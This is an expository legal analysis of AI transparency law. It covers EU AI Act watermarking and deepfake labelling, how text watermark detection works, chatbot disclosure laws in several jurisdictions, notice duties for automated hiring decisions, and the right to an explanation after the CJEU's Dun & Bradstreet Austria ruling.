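Plain text has no place for metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark there, and only for texts longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), which is about 150 words according to Uuk. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (John Kirchenbauer, Jonas Geiping, Yuxin Wen and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known method. Before the model picks each token, the system uses a secret key and the preceding token to select a random part of the vocabulary, the "green" tokens, and makes them slightly more likely. A detector that has the key recreates the green lists and counts the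 green tokens, so a longer text gives it more evidence.

If half of the vocabulary is green each time, an unmarked text of T tokens will contain about T/2 green ones. The detector measures how far the actual number, G, exceeds this:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Suppose 62% of the tokens in a marked text are green. With 200 tokens, G is 124 and z is about 3.4, which an unmarked text would reach by chance about once in 3,000 times. With 50 tokens, G is 31 and z is only 1.7, which happens by chance about once in 22 times, so a school that accused pupils on that basis would soon accuse an innocent one. Paraphrasing half of the 200-token text also lowers z to about 1.7.

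Signatories must offer detection for free, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests. Bontcheva and colleagues let providers restrict the detector for plain text to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and authorities, until the technique becomes more reliable. The reason is sensible, but the restriction prevents ordinary readers from checking a suspicious article themselves. It fits poorly with the Commission's guidelines, which say that people exposed to the content should have access to detection.

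A negative result also proves little. The Code requires each provider's tool to detect that provider's own marks, so a detector may find nothing in an image made with another company's system. Someone may also have removed the mark, or used a model whose maker never added one. Signatories' terms of use must prohibit tampering with metadata, but for open-source systems a recommendation in the documentation is enough. Forensic detectors, which look for traces of AI in unmarked content, are optional because Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider them mature enough.

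The extra time for older systems ended on 2 December 2026, but nobody has to go back and mark content from before August.

### Visible labels on deepfakes and public-interest text

Paragraph 4 requires deployers to label deepfakes with a disclosure that people can see or hear without any tool. A shop that publishes a deepfake therefore can't rely on the software company's hidden mark.

Under the Act, a *deepfake* is an AI-generated or AI-altered picture, sound recording or video that resembles something existing, such as a person, place or event, and that people would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented woman praising a face cream can be a deepfake even though she resembles nobody in particular. This reading suits the purpose of the rule, because viewers can't tell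 whether she exists, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "existing", and an advertiser might well challenge it.

Content can count as a deepfake even if nobody intends to deceive. A realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on the year's results counts, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't. The deployer must also consider the less experienced members of its likely audience. A video may count if children will probably see it and take it for real, even if most adults wouldn't.

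The label should appear at the start of a video, and again later if people are likely to join partway through. The Code specifies how labels should be designed and placed, and its annex contains an EU icon that anyone can use. Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional may disclose the deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work. If a piece is both creative and informative, such as a documentary with invented footage, the normal labelling rules apply.

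For text, the duty covers only what a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. This includes an AI-written summary of a newspaper's report on a town council decision, but not a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user.

Even then, the publisher needs no label if a competent person has reviewed the substance of the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The review must include fact-checking, so a quick grammar check is not enough. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. Most newspapers with a working editorial process can probably avoid labels, so readers can't conclude from a missing label that a person wrote the article.

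The largest gap concerns private individuals. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the deployer's duties, and the guidelines apply this exemption even to deepfakes posted on social media. A platform that only hosts the video isn't a deployer either. The provider of the AI system that generated the video must still mark it, but viewers benefit only if the mark survives and someone shows it to them. The Commission merely encourages platforms to preserve marks. The largest platforms must also reduce systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, which suggests prominent labels as one measure.

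### One agent and the notices it owes

Suppose the furniture shop uses an AI agent from a software company to handle complaints. A customer writes that her new sofa arrived with a torn cover. The agent chats with her, generates a picture of the sofa with a grey replacement cover, and emails the carrier's depot to arrange a collection.

The software company must make sure the chat begins with a notice, such as "You are chatting with an AI agent acting for the shop". Complaints handling is one of the riskier settings, so a permanent label beside the chat or a later reminder is probably also necessary. If the customer asks whether she is talking to a person, the agent must tell her she isn't.

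The software company must again give the picture a machine-readable mark. If it follows the Code, it attaches signed metadata and embeds a watermark. The shop has to decide whether the picture is also a deepfake. The picture shows a realistic object, and the customer could easily mistake it for a photograph of the cover she will receive. If the fabric looks better than the real one, the picture is close to the Commission's example of a product image that misleads buyers about the product's appearance. The shop should print "AI-generated image" on it. A simple line drawing of how to fit the cover would need only the machine-readable mark.

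The clerk at the depot has not seen the notice in the chat, so the email needs its own. It could open with "An AI agent wrote this message on behalf of the shop". The notice would be unnecessary if only another machine read the depot's emails, but the software company can't know that in advance, so it should build the notice in. At 80 words, the email is too short for the Code's watermark requirement, and the rule on published text does not apply because the email is private correspondence.

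If a shop employee checked the email and sent it herself, the clerk would be dealing with her, so the notice about the agent would no longer be needed.

### Rules in the United States, South Korea and China

The laws below regulate the same chatbot in quite different ways. The table gives the non-European laws as they stood at the start of 2026.

| Law | Trigger | Timing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
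| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Direct interaction with AI, unless obvious | By the first interaction; reminders in riskier settings | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 1001 | A bot that deceives people about its identity to sell something or influence a vote | No fixed moment | None of its own; up to $2,500 per violation under unfair competition law |
| California SB 243 | A companion chatbot that a reasonable person could take for a human | No fixed moment; every three hours for known minors | Users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
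| Utah AI Policy Act | A consumer clearly asks, or a regulated professional uses AI in a high-risk interaction | When asked; at the start for professionals | Administrative fine of $2,500 per violation |
| New York companion law | Any AI companion | At the start, though not more than once a day, and every three hours | $15,000 per day |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | A product or service that uses generative or high-impact AI | In advance | 30 million won (under €20,000) |
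| China's labelling measures | AI-generated text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes | On the content itself | None of their own; other laws apply |

The furniture shop's chatbot would need a notice from the start in the EU, and probably in South Korea. In Utah, the shop would have to disclose the AI only if the customer clearly asked. California's older law would apply only if the shop used the bot to deceive the customer for one of the listed purposes. The companion laws in California and New York exclude bots that businesses use only for customer service. Legislators in both states were mainly concerned about emotional dependence and suicide, and both laws also require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

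New York's fixed interval is easier to check than the EU's flexible standard. An inspector can time three hours, whereas a provider and a regulator may disagree about whether a conversation was risky enough to need a reminder. But a fixed interval can miss the moment when a reminder would help, such as when a user starts to believe, 20 minutes into a conversation, that the companion loves him.

California also has a law on AI-made content, the AI Transparency Act, which its legislature scheduled to start on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. It requires providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool, but it does not cover text. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of a violation counts separately.

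South Korea's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires both advance notice of AI use and labels on generated content. Realistic synthetic media must carry a disclosure that users can clearly recognise. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

China's measures, in force since September 2025, reach further along the distribution chain. Providers must add visible labels to content that could confuse the public, and hidden labels in the metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden labels and tell viewers when content is, may be or appears to be AI-generated. People who post such content must declare it. The measures therefore cover a private individual's deepfake, which the EU's labelling duty does not, but they also require platforms to inspect everyone's uploads.

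### Supervision and compliance since August 2026

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50, and the AI Office supervises providers whose systems run on their own general-purpose models. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a market surveillance authority, but they may have trouble finding the right office, since most member states had not notified a contact point by the summer.

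For small and medium-sized companies, the cap on fines is the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover. A software company with a turnover of €4 million can therefore be fined at most €120,000. Jarovsky notes that the lower cap also applies to small mid-caps that break the marking rule.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, companies can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means and should compare their measures with those in the code. The Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and access. Signing does not give immunity, but authorities may reduce a fine for a company that has kept its commitments.

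Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the Act. Uuk reports that the company said the watermark adds no hidden characters, has no practical effect on quality, and can't identify a person or a conversation. Some critics replied that any method that influences a model's word choice must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, answered that quality suffers only in very short texts, which was the reason for the 200-token threshold.

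Uuk summarises comments that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge made to the news site POLITICO about a more practical problem. Pasquarelli said AI companies will need to work with platforms to make the marks visible. Most people who see a suspicious picture on their phone will not upload it to a detector, let alone try several companies' detectors.

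## Notice that an automated system will help decide

A woman who applies online for a warehouse manager job may never learn that software ranked the applications before anyone read them. She doesn't chat with the software or see anything it produces, so a chatbot's disclosure that it is an AI wouldn't help her. Several laws therefore require the organisation making the decision to tell her about the software, usually in advance. A notice given in advance can describe how the system works in general, but it can't explain her result because there isn't one yet.

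Of the rules below, only the GDPR's, New York City's and Illinois's bind organisations in early December 2026.

| Rule | Applies from | Trigger | When the notice is due | Opt-out or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) | May 2018 | A solely automated decision | On collecting data from the person; within a month for data from elsewhere | Human intervention and a right to contest, in most cases |
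| AI Act, Article 26(7) | December 2027; August 2028 for regulated products | A high-risk system at the workplace | Before use | None of its own |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | December 2027 | A system in a listed use that makes decisions about people or assists in making them | Not stated | None of its own |
| California regulations | January 2027 | A significant decision without human involvement | On or before collecting the data | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions |
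| Colorado SB 26-189 | January 2027, unless litigation delays it | A system that materially influences a decision | Before use | Human review after an adverse outcome, if commercially reasonable |
| New York City Local Law 144 | July 2023 (enforcement) | A tool that replaces or substantially assists an employer's discretion | Ten business days before use | A request that the employer may refuse |
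| Illinois Human Rights Act | January 2026 | AI used in hiring and other employment decisions | Left to the state's rules | None |

### The European rules

Article 13(2)(f) of the GDPR applies when an organisation collects data directly from a person, for example through an application form. Article 14(2)(g) applies when it gets the data elsewhere, such as from a credit agency. Both require the organisation to tell the person that it makes solely automated decisions and to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, the significance of the processing and its likely consequences for her. "We may use automated tools to process your application" would not be enough, because it leaves out the logic and the consequences.

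Article 14 sets a fairly loose deadline. A recruitment agency that gathers profiles from a networking site could screen them with software the same day and send the notices three weeks later. It may not have to send them at all if informing everyone would take disproportionate effort.

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

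The AI Act's notices will cover many more decisions but contain less information. Under Article 26(7), an employer must tell workers and their representatives that they will be subject to a high-risk system before it uses the system at the workplace. Article 26(11) covers the job applicant, who is not yet a worker, and the bank's loan applicant. It requires deployers of systems in listed uses to tell people that they are subject to the system if it makes, or "assists" in making, decisions about them.

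Neither paragraph requires the deployer to describe the system's logic. A recital says that the notice under Article 26(11) should include the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation, but recitals are not binding by themselves. Article 26(11) also sets no deadline, so a bank might argue that a sentence in the refusal letter is enough, although a notice at that stage can't help the applicant decide whether to apply. The European Union's 2026 amendment requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which could settle the question.

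If a chatbot conducts the job interview, the employer can combine these notices with the one that Article 50 requires.

### California

California's rules come from its privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). They apply to any business that has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information, according to *A view from DC*, a column for a privacy professionals' association (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). "Consumers" includes employees and job applicants.

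The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover decisions to provide or deny lending, housing, education, work or healthcare. Their coverage of lending is limited because the CCPA exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, which usually includes the information in a bank's loan applications. The rules therefore matter more for job applicants than for borrowers.

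The business must give a "pre-use notice" at or before the point when it collects the data. The notice must state the specific purpose, and "to make a significant decision" is too vague. It must also explain in plain language:

- how the technology processes personal information, and which categories of information affect its output
- what kind of output it produces, such as a score, and how the business uses it
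- how the business would decide if the person opted out
- what rights the person has, and that the business may not retaliate against her for using them

The business may explain how the system works on a linked page and may leave out trade secrets. If a person takes part in the decision but does too little to count as "human involvement", the notice must describe that person's role. An employer therefore can't present a recruiter who only clicks "approve" as a decision-maker.

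People can opt out, but the exceptions are broad. A business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who understands the output, considers any information they send and has authority to change the decision. In admissions and hiring, a business does not have to offer either an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the system only to assess ability to perform, and the system works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. A similar exception covers the allocation of work and pay. The business judges, at least initially, whether its system works, but its notice must name the exception it relies on.

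The rejected applicant can still make a "request to access". The business must then explain the purpose, the logic, the outcome and how it used the output. The explanation of the logic must let her understand how the system processed her data to produce her result, and may include the parameters and her score. This is closer to a local explanation than anything in the pre-use notice. If the business used the system on her more than four times in a year, it may summarise the results.

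### Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers the same areas as California's rules, plus insurance and essential government services. It has no revenue threshold, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that it applies to nonprofit organisations. It covers refusals to provide a service, and can also cover prices or terms that are bad enough to limit someone's access to the service.

Before a decision that affects a person, the deployer has to state clearly that it uses or will use the technology in that decision, and explain how she can get more information. A prominent public notice near the point of interaction, such as a link beside the "Apply" button, is enough.

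People get most of the information after a decision goes against them. Within 30 days, the deployer must send them a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also tell them how to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. They can ask for a human review and correct inaccurate data, but they cannot correct a score or prediction.

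Unlike Colorado's repealed 2024 act, the statute does not expressly require the deployer to tell her the main reasons for the decision. The human reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the output, so the reviewer may know that short job tenures lowered her score, while she knows only that the employer used her work history. The reviewer must also be trained, look at the underlying evidence and not simply default to the system's output. But the deployer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

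The software's developer must give the deployer the information it needs for these disclosures and tell it if anything has been withheld. The AI Act has no equally direct rule.

A lender that sends the refusal notice required by federal credit law doesn't have to send a second one for Colorado if the federal notice contains what Colorado requires. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement begins, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

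The attorney general's department published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026 and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October. The department said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after the final rules, arguing that such a statement doesn't bind the department. Its complaint about timing is reasonable because companies may see the final rules only days or weeks before they must follow them. However, the duty to post a notice is in the statute, and companies have known about it since May.

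### New York City and Illinois

New York City's Local Law 144 covers only hiring and promotion. At least ten business days before using an "automated employment decision tool", an employer or employment agency must notify candidates who live in the city. The notice must list the job qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess. The employer must also publish the type and source of the data and the data retention policy, or provide them on written request.

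The employer can put the notice in the job advertisement, on the careers page or in an email. The notice must explain how candidates can request a different selection process or an accommodation, but the city's rules do not require the employer to provide a different process. The law does not give candidates a right to an explanation of their own result.

The employer also needs an independent bias audit from the past year and must publish a summary. The main figure in the audit is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.75. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

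The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. These amounts are small for a large employer, but each day of unaudited use and each missing notice counts as a separate violation.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, requires employers to give notice when they use AI for purposes such as recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. The statute leaves the timing and form of the notice to the state's Department of Human Rights, and it does not require an explanation of how the tool works. It requires notice to "an employee", although recruitment and hiring mostly concern people who aren't employees yet. An employer would be unwise to rely on that wording to avoid notifying applicants.

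An older Illinois law is stricter but covers only video interviews. Before using AI to analyse a recorded interview, an employer must notify the applicant, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get her consent. She can refuse, but the law does not guarantee her another kind of interview.

### How human involvement takes a system outside the rules

The laws differ on how much software must contribute to a decision before the notice duty applies. The GDPR duty applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated. In California, the software must replace human decision-making or "substantially replace" it. New York City includes tools that "substantially assist", Colorado those that "materially influence", and the AI Act those that "assist". The Illinois statute has no such threshold.

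These words are less informative than the definitions behind them. "Substantially assist" sounds broad, but the city's rules limit it to three situations:

- The employer relies only on the tool's output.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement.

A score that counts for 34% of a decision, alongside two criteria worth 33% each, is therefore covered. If the employer weights all three equally, it needs neither a notice nor an audit, even though little has changed for the candidates.

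Suppose 400 people apply for the warehouse job and software scores them all. The table shows which laws would require a notice if all of the laws were in force and applied to the employer.

| Law | The software rejects low scores and nobody reads those applications | A recruiter approves the software's list without reading the applications | A recruiter reads every application, gives the score no more weight than other criteria, and can depart from it |
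|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California | Yes | Yes | No, if she knows how to interpret the score |
| Colorado | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the score affects the outcome |
| New York City | Yes | Yes | No |
| Illinois | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A rejection counts as a human decision only if a person was involved in rejecting that applicant. Suppose software shortlists 40 of 400 applicants and a recruiter chooses among those 40. If nobody looked at the other 360 applications, the software alone rejected them, even if the employer says that a human makes every hiring decision.

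Under the GDPR, token human involvement doesn't stop a decision from being solely automated. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A refusal signed by a bank officer can therefore still fall under Article 22, which covers solely automated decisions, but the credit agency, not the bank, may have made the automated decision.

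The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that substantially facilitates human decisions, for example by producing a score that a reviewer uses as a key factor. The final version dropped this, so a business can now avoid the rules by involving a person enough in the decision, as National Law Review points out.

That isn't necessarily bad for applicants, who may prefer a careful review of their application to a notice. But the test is what the reviewer knows, does and is allowed to do, not how often she disagrees with the software. A recruiter who follows the score in 398 of 400 cases may have studied every application or none, and applicants can't tell which. They also wouldn't know to ask, because an employer that thinks the rules don't apply to it sends no notice.

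The AI Act is harder to avoid in this way. It exempts systems that pose no significant risk unless they profile people, and software that scores applicants on their work history and abilities almost certainly profiles them.

### What happened under Local Law 144

New York City's law has been enforceable the longest of the American rules in the first table. In the main study of how employers responded, *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

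The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a notice might not use such a tool, or might give the tool's score no more weight than anything else. It might have sent its notice by email, where the students would not have seen it. Only the employer knows which is true, so an outsider who finds no notice can't distinguish an employer that is breaking the law from one the law doesn't cover. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

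The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may select people from different groups at similar rates, but an employer with a bad result could also have published nothing, either because it stopped using the tool or because it decided that the law did not apply.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can question companies directly, but it relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the first two years. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, which misrouted three-quarters of them.

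The auditors' cases were "potential" violations, so they do not establish how often employers broke the law. The gap between one and 17 still suggests that the department was missing many cases. Waiting for complaints is also a poor way to enforce a duty to notify, because people who aren't notified are the least likely to know they have grounds to complain.

Colorado could have the same problem, since its trigger also depends on how a company uses a score internally. Its deployers must at least keep records of their compliance for three years, and the attorney general can request them. The legislature also let the attorney general define "materially influence" through presumptions and examples. The October draft contains such a presumption, which the Chamber wants narrowed.

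### A specimen notice for a hiring tool

Suppose a logistics company recruits warehouse managers in Dublin, New York, Chicago, Denver and Los Angeles using RankFit, a fictional tool that automatically rejects low-scoring applications. The company could show every applicant the same notice at the top of the application form.

| Sentence in the notice | Rules it serves |
|---|---|
| "We will use an AI system called RankFit to help decide who gets an interview for this job." | All of them, including AI Act Article 26(11) |
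| "RankFit compares your work history, qualifications and answers on this form with the requirements in the job advertisement, and gives you a score from 0 to 100." | GDPR (logic); California (categories of data and type of output); New York City (characteristics assessed) |
| "It rejects applications that score below 50, and a recruiter reads the rest." | GDPR (consequences); California (use of the output and the human's role) |
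| "If it rejects yours, you can send us more information and ask for a review by a recruiter who can overturn the decision." | California (appeal in place of an opt-out); GDPR (human intervention); Colorado (human review) |
| "You can also ask how RankFit processed your data and why we made our decision." | California (right to access); AI Act (right to an explanation, under the recital) |
| "We will not treat you worse for using these rights." | California |
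| "If you live in New York City, we will wait at least ten business days before scoring your application, and you can ask for a different selection process or a disability accommodation." | New York City |
| "We use only the data in your application and delete it after 12 months." | New York City (source and retention); GDPR (storage period) |
| "To make any of these requests or get more information, use the form linked below." | California, Colorado and New York City (instructions) |

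The company needs more than the notice to use the tool lawfully. In Dublin, it needs a legal ground under Article 22 for rejecting people automatically, and in New York it needs the bias audit. In Denver, it must also send the longer disclosure to everyone it rejects.

If the company had a recruiter read every application properly, the third sentence would be false, and the GDPR and California might no longer require a notice about the tool. Colorado, Illinois and, from December 2027, the AI Act would still require one. An employer that recruits in all these places would probably find it simpler to give everyone the same notice than to work out which applicants are entitled to it.

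None of these laws expressly requires the notice to include the tool's error rate. The notice for a scoring model that is noticeably less accurate for people under 25 could be the same as the notice for one that works equally well for everyone.

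## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

The warehouse applicant may have learned from a notice that software would score her application. If the software rejects her, several laws let her ask why, but they differ on how much the organisation has to tell her. The most detailed EU ruling on this question came from a dispute over a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month.

### The €10 phone contract

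*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a woman identified as CK. A mobile operator refused to sign or extend a contract with her because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough for the monthly payment.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret protected anything it hadn't already told her. Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency in October 2019. The agency had given CK her score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had counted equally, but the court found that this didn't let her understand how the agency had arrived at the score.

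The agency still gave her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough, so CK sued again. The Administrative Court in Vienna then had to work out what the agency owed her. It also noticed that the information CK had received, including the score, showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had turned her down for poor credit.

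The court appointed an expert, who concluded that the agency had to give CK at least:

- the personal data it had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value (for example, whether everyone aged 25 to 29 is treated alike)

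To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice in February 2022. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, more than five years after CK had won the judgment she was trying to enforce.

### Why a formula is not enough

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. A company that makes such a decision must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The company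 must do this even if its model is complicated.

The Court reasoned mainly from the purpose of the right. Article 22 lets people give their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without knowing the reasons. The Court also compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch version uses a word for "useful" and the Romanian version a word for "relevant", while the German and English words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation that is easy to read but not useful is insufficient.

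Under paragraph 59 of the judgment, a company does not meet the standard by handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the process in detail. An invented example shows why. Suppose an agency estimates the risk *p* that a customer won't pay as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3.2 + 0.9a + 1.1b

Here *a* is the number of times the customer has moved house in three years and *b* is the number of payments she has missed. She has moved twice and missed one payment, so z is −0.3 and her risk is about 43%. The operator accepts customers with a risk of up to 30%, so it refuses her.

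The formula is complete and correct, but most people couldn't work out the reason for a decision from it, and real credit models have many more inputs. A description of every step in a model made of several thousand decision trees would fill a long book, and the customer still wouldn't know which steps had mattered.

Paragraph 62 suggests that the Vienna court could instead find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. In the example, the agency could write: "We used your recent moves and missed payments. With one move instead of two, your estimated risk would have been 23%, and with no missed payment it would have been 20%. The operator accepts up to 30%." The customer would then know what to check. Perhaps she moved only once and the agency counted a misspelled address as a second move.

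The Court did not approve such statements for every case. It left the decision to the Vienna court, and the company must still show which data it used. An agency that mentioned only the house move would hide the missed payment, even though its statement about the move would be true.

The words "actually applied" may be the most demanding part of the judgment, because they require the explanation to be faithful to how the decision was made. If CK never received the credit profile that the operator relied on, she can get it through the ordinary right of access to her data. The agency must also explain why that profile differed from the favourable score it had shown her.

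The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself, but the Court of Justice did not adopt that test. She can check whether her own data are correct, but she'll probably need an authority or a court to find out whether the agency has described its calculation truthfully.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a company's trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union found this incompatible with the GDPR, because a member state can't decide in advance the outcome of every conflict between access and secrecy.

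A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person gets to see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, which would include the twelve months of scores on the expert's list. The authority or court may limit what she learns, but it shouldn't withhold everything.

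An authority could let the agency in the example keep the numbers 0.9 and 1.1 secret but still require it to tell the customer that her two moves raised her estimated risk. Companies usually have a stronger claim to keep the exact weights secret than to hide the fact that they consider house moves.

The judgment is unclear about when a company must involve the authority. Read literally, it requires this whenever a company withholds protected information. Authorities could hardly handle that many files, so the duty will probably matter mainly after someone complains. That makes the procedure slow for anyone with a small claim, and few people would pursue a €10 contract as far as CK did.

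### The earlier dispute over the right to explanation

Before the judgment, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that the GDPR gave people only a right to general information about how a system works.

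They had good textual arguments. The regulation mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in recital 71, which isn't binding. Legislators left such an explanation out of the safeguards listed in Article 22, although Parliament had wanted it included. The information required by Articles 13 and 14 is due before any decision exists, so it can't explain a result. Article 15 repeats the wording of those articles, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences", and the three authors concluded that it covered nothing more.

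Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), arguing that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, at least to exercise her other rights under the GDPR. They also doubted that one can separate explaining a system from explaining a decision, since someone who really understands how a model turns inputs into outputs, and knows her own inputs, can work out why she got her result.

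The Court's reasoning in CK's case is much closer to that of Selbst and Powles. It relied on recital 71 as well as on the purpose of the right, so the recital influenced the outcome even though it is not binding. Paragraph 62 also comes close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed with Chris Russell in 2017 as a way to inform people without opening up the model.

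The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 had already settled who must give the explanation. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a negative score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation, and the bank would have had to explain the decision without the necessary information. The Court avoided this by treating the score itself as the automated decision where the lender draws strongly on it.

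Both judgments apply only to decisions that are solely automated. A lender and an agency can also dispute whether the lender drew "strongly" on the score or merely looked at it.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the same "digital omnibus" that delayed parts of the AI Act. The proposal would rewrite Article 22 to make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would make such decisions easier for companies to justify. Companies would still have to explain them, because the proposal doesn't change the wording of Article 15(1)(h).

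Another proposed change would let companies refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might cite this to refuse an explanation to a borrower who wants material for a lawsuit. The objection should fail if she is contesting an automated decision, since the GDPR gives her the right to do so, but it could cause delay.

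EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper from a network of digital rights groups and its allies, warns that the data proposals could also narrow what counts as personal data in practice. That would weaken every right that depends on that definition. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German consultancy usd, agreement on the remaining parts of the package is expected in the first half of 2027, so the *CK* judgment stands for now.

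### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act's right to an explanation does not require a solely automated decision. It can therefore help people whose case a human also looked at. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for an explanation if three conditions hold:

- The deployer made a decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply.
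- The decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way.
- She considers that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The last condition depends on her own view, so a bank can't reject her request merely because it thinks the refusal did her no harm. Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, describes Article 86 as the Act's only right for affected persons. Anyone can use the Act's other remedy for individuals, a complaint to a market surveillance authority.

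The law is less clear about how much the output must have influenced the decision. The article requires only that the decision be "on the basis of" the output, whereas recital 171 (reproduced on the legal site Springlex) refers to a decision "based mainly upon" it. A recruiter who gives a score the same weight as an interview and a reference has used it as a basis, but hardly as the main one. The article should prevail because it is the binding text, though the employer would probably cite the recital.

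**What the deployer must explain.** The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover two things: the "role of the AI system" in reaching the decision, and the decision's "main elements". For the refused borrower, it might read:

"Our software estimated a 14% risk that you would not repay, and we normally refuse applications above 10%. A credit officer then checked your payslips and bank statements and agreed with the refusal. Your existing repayments take 41% of your income, and you started your current job four months ago."

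The first two sentences describe the software's role, and the last gives the main elements of the officer's decision. The borrower still doesn't know why the software arrived at 14%, and it is debatable whether Article 86 entitles her to find out. Article 86 does not contain the GDPR's phrase "logic involved", so a bank could argue that it has to explain its own decision but not the model.

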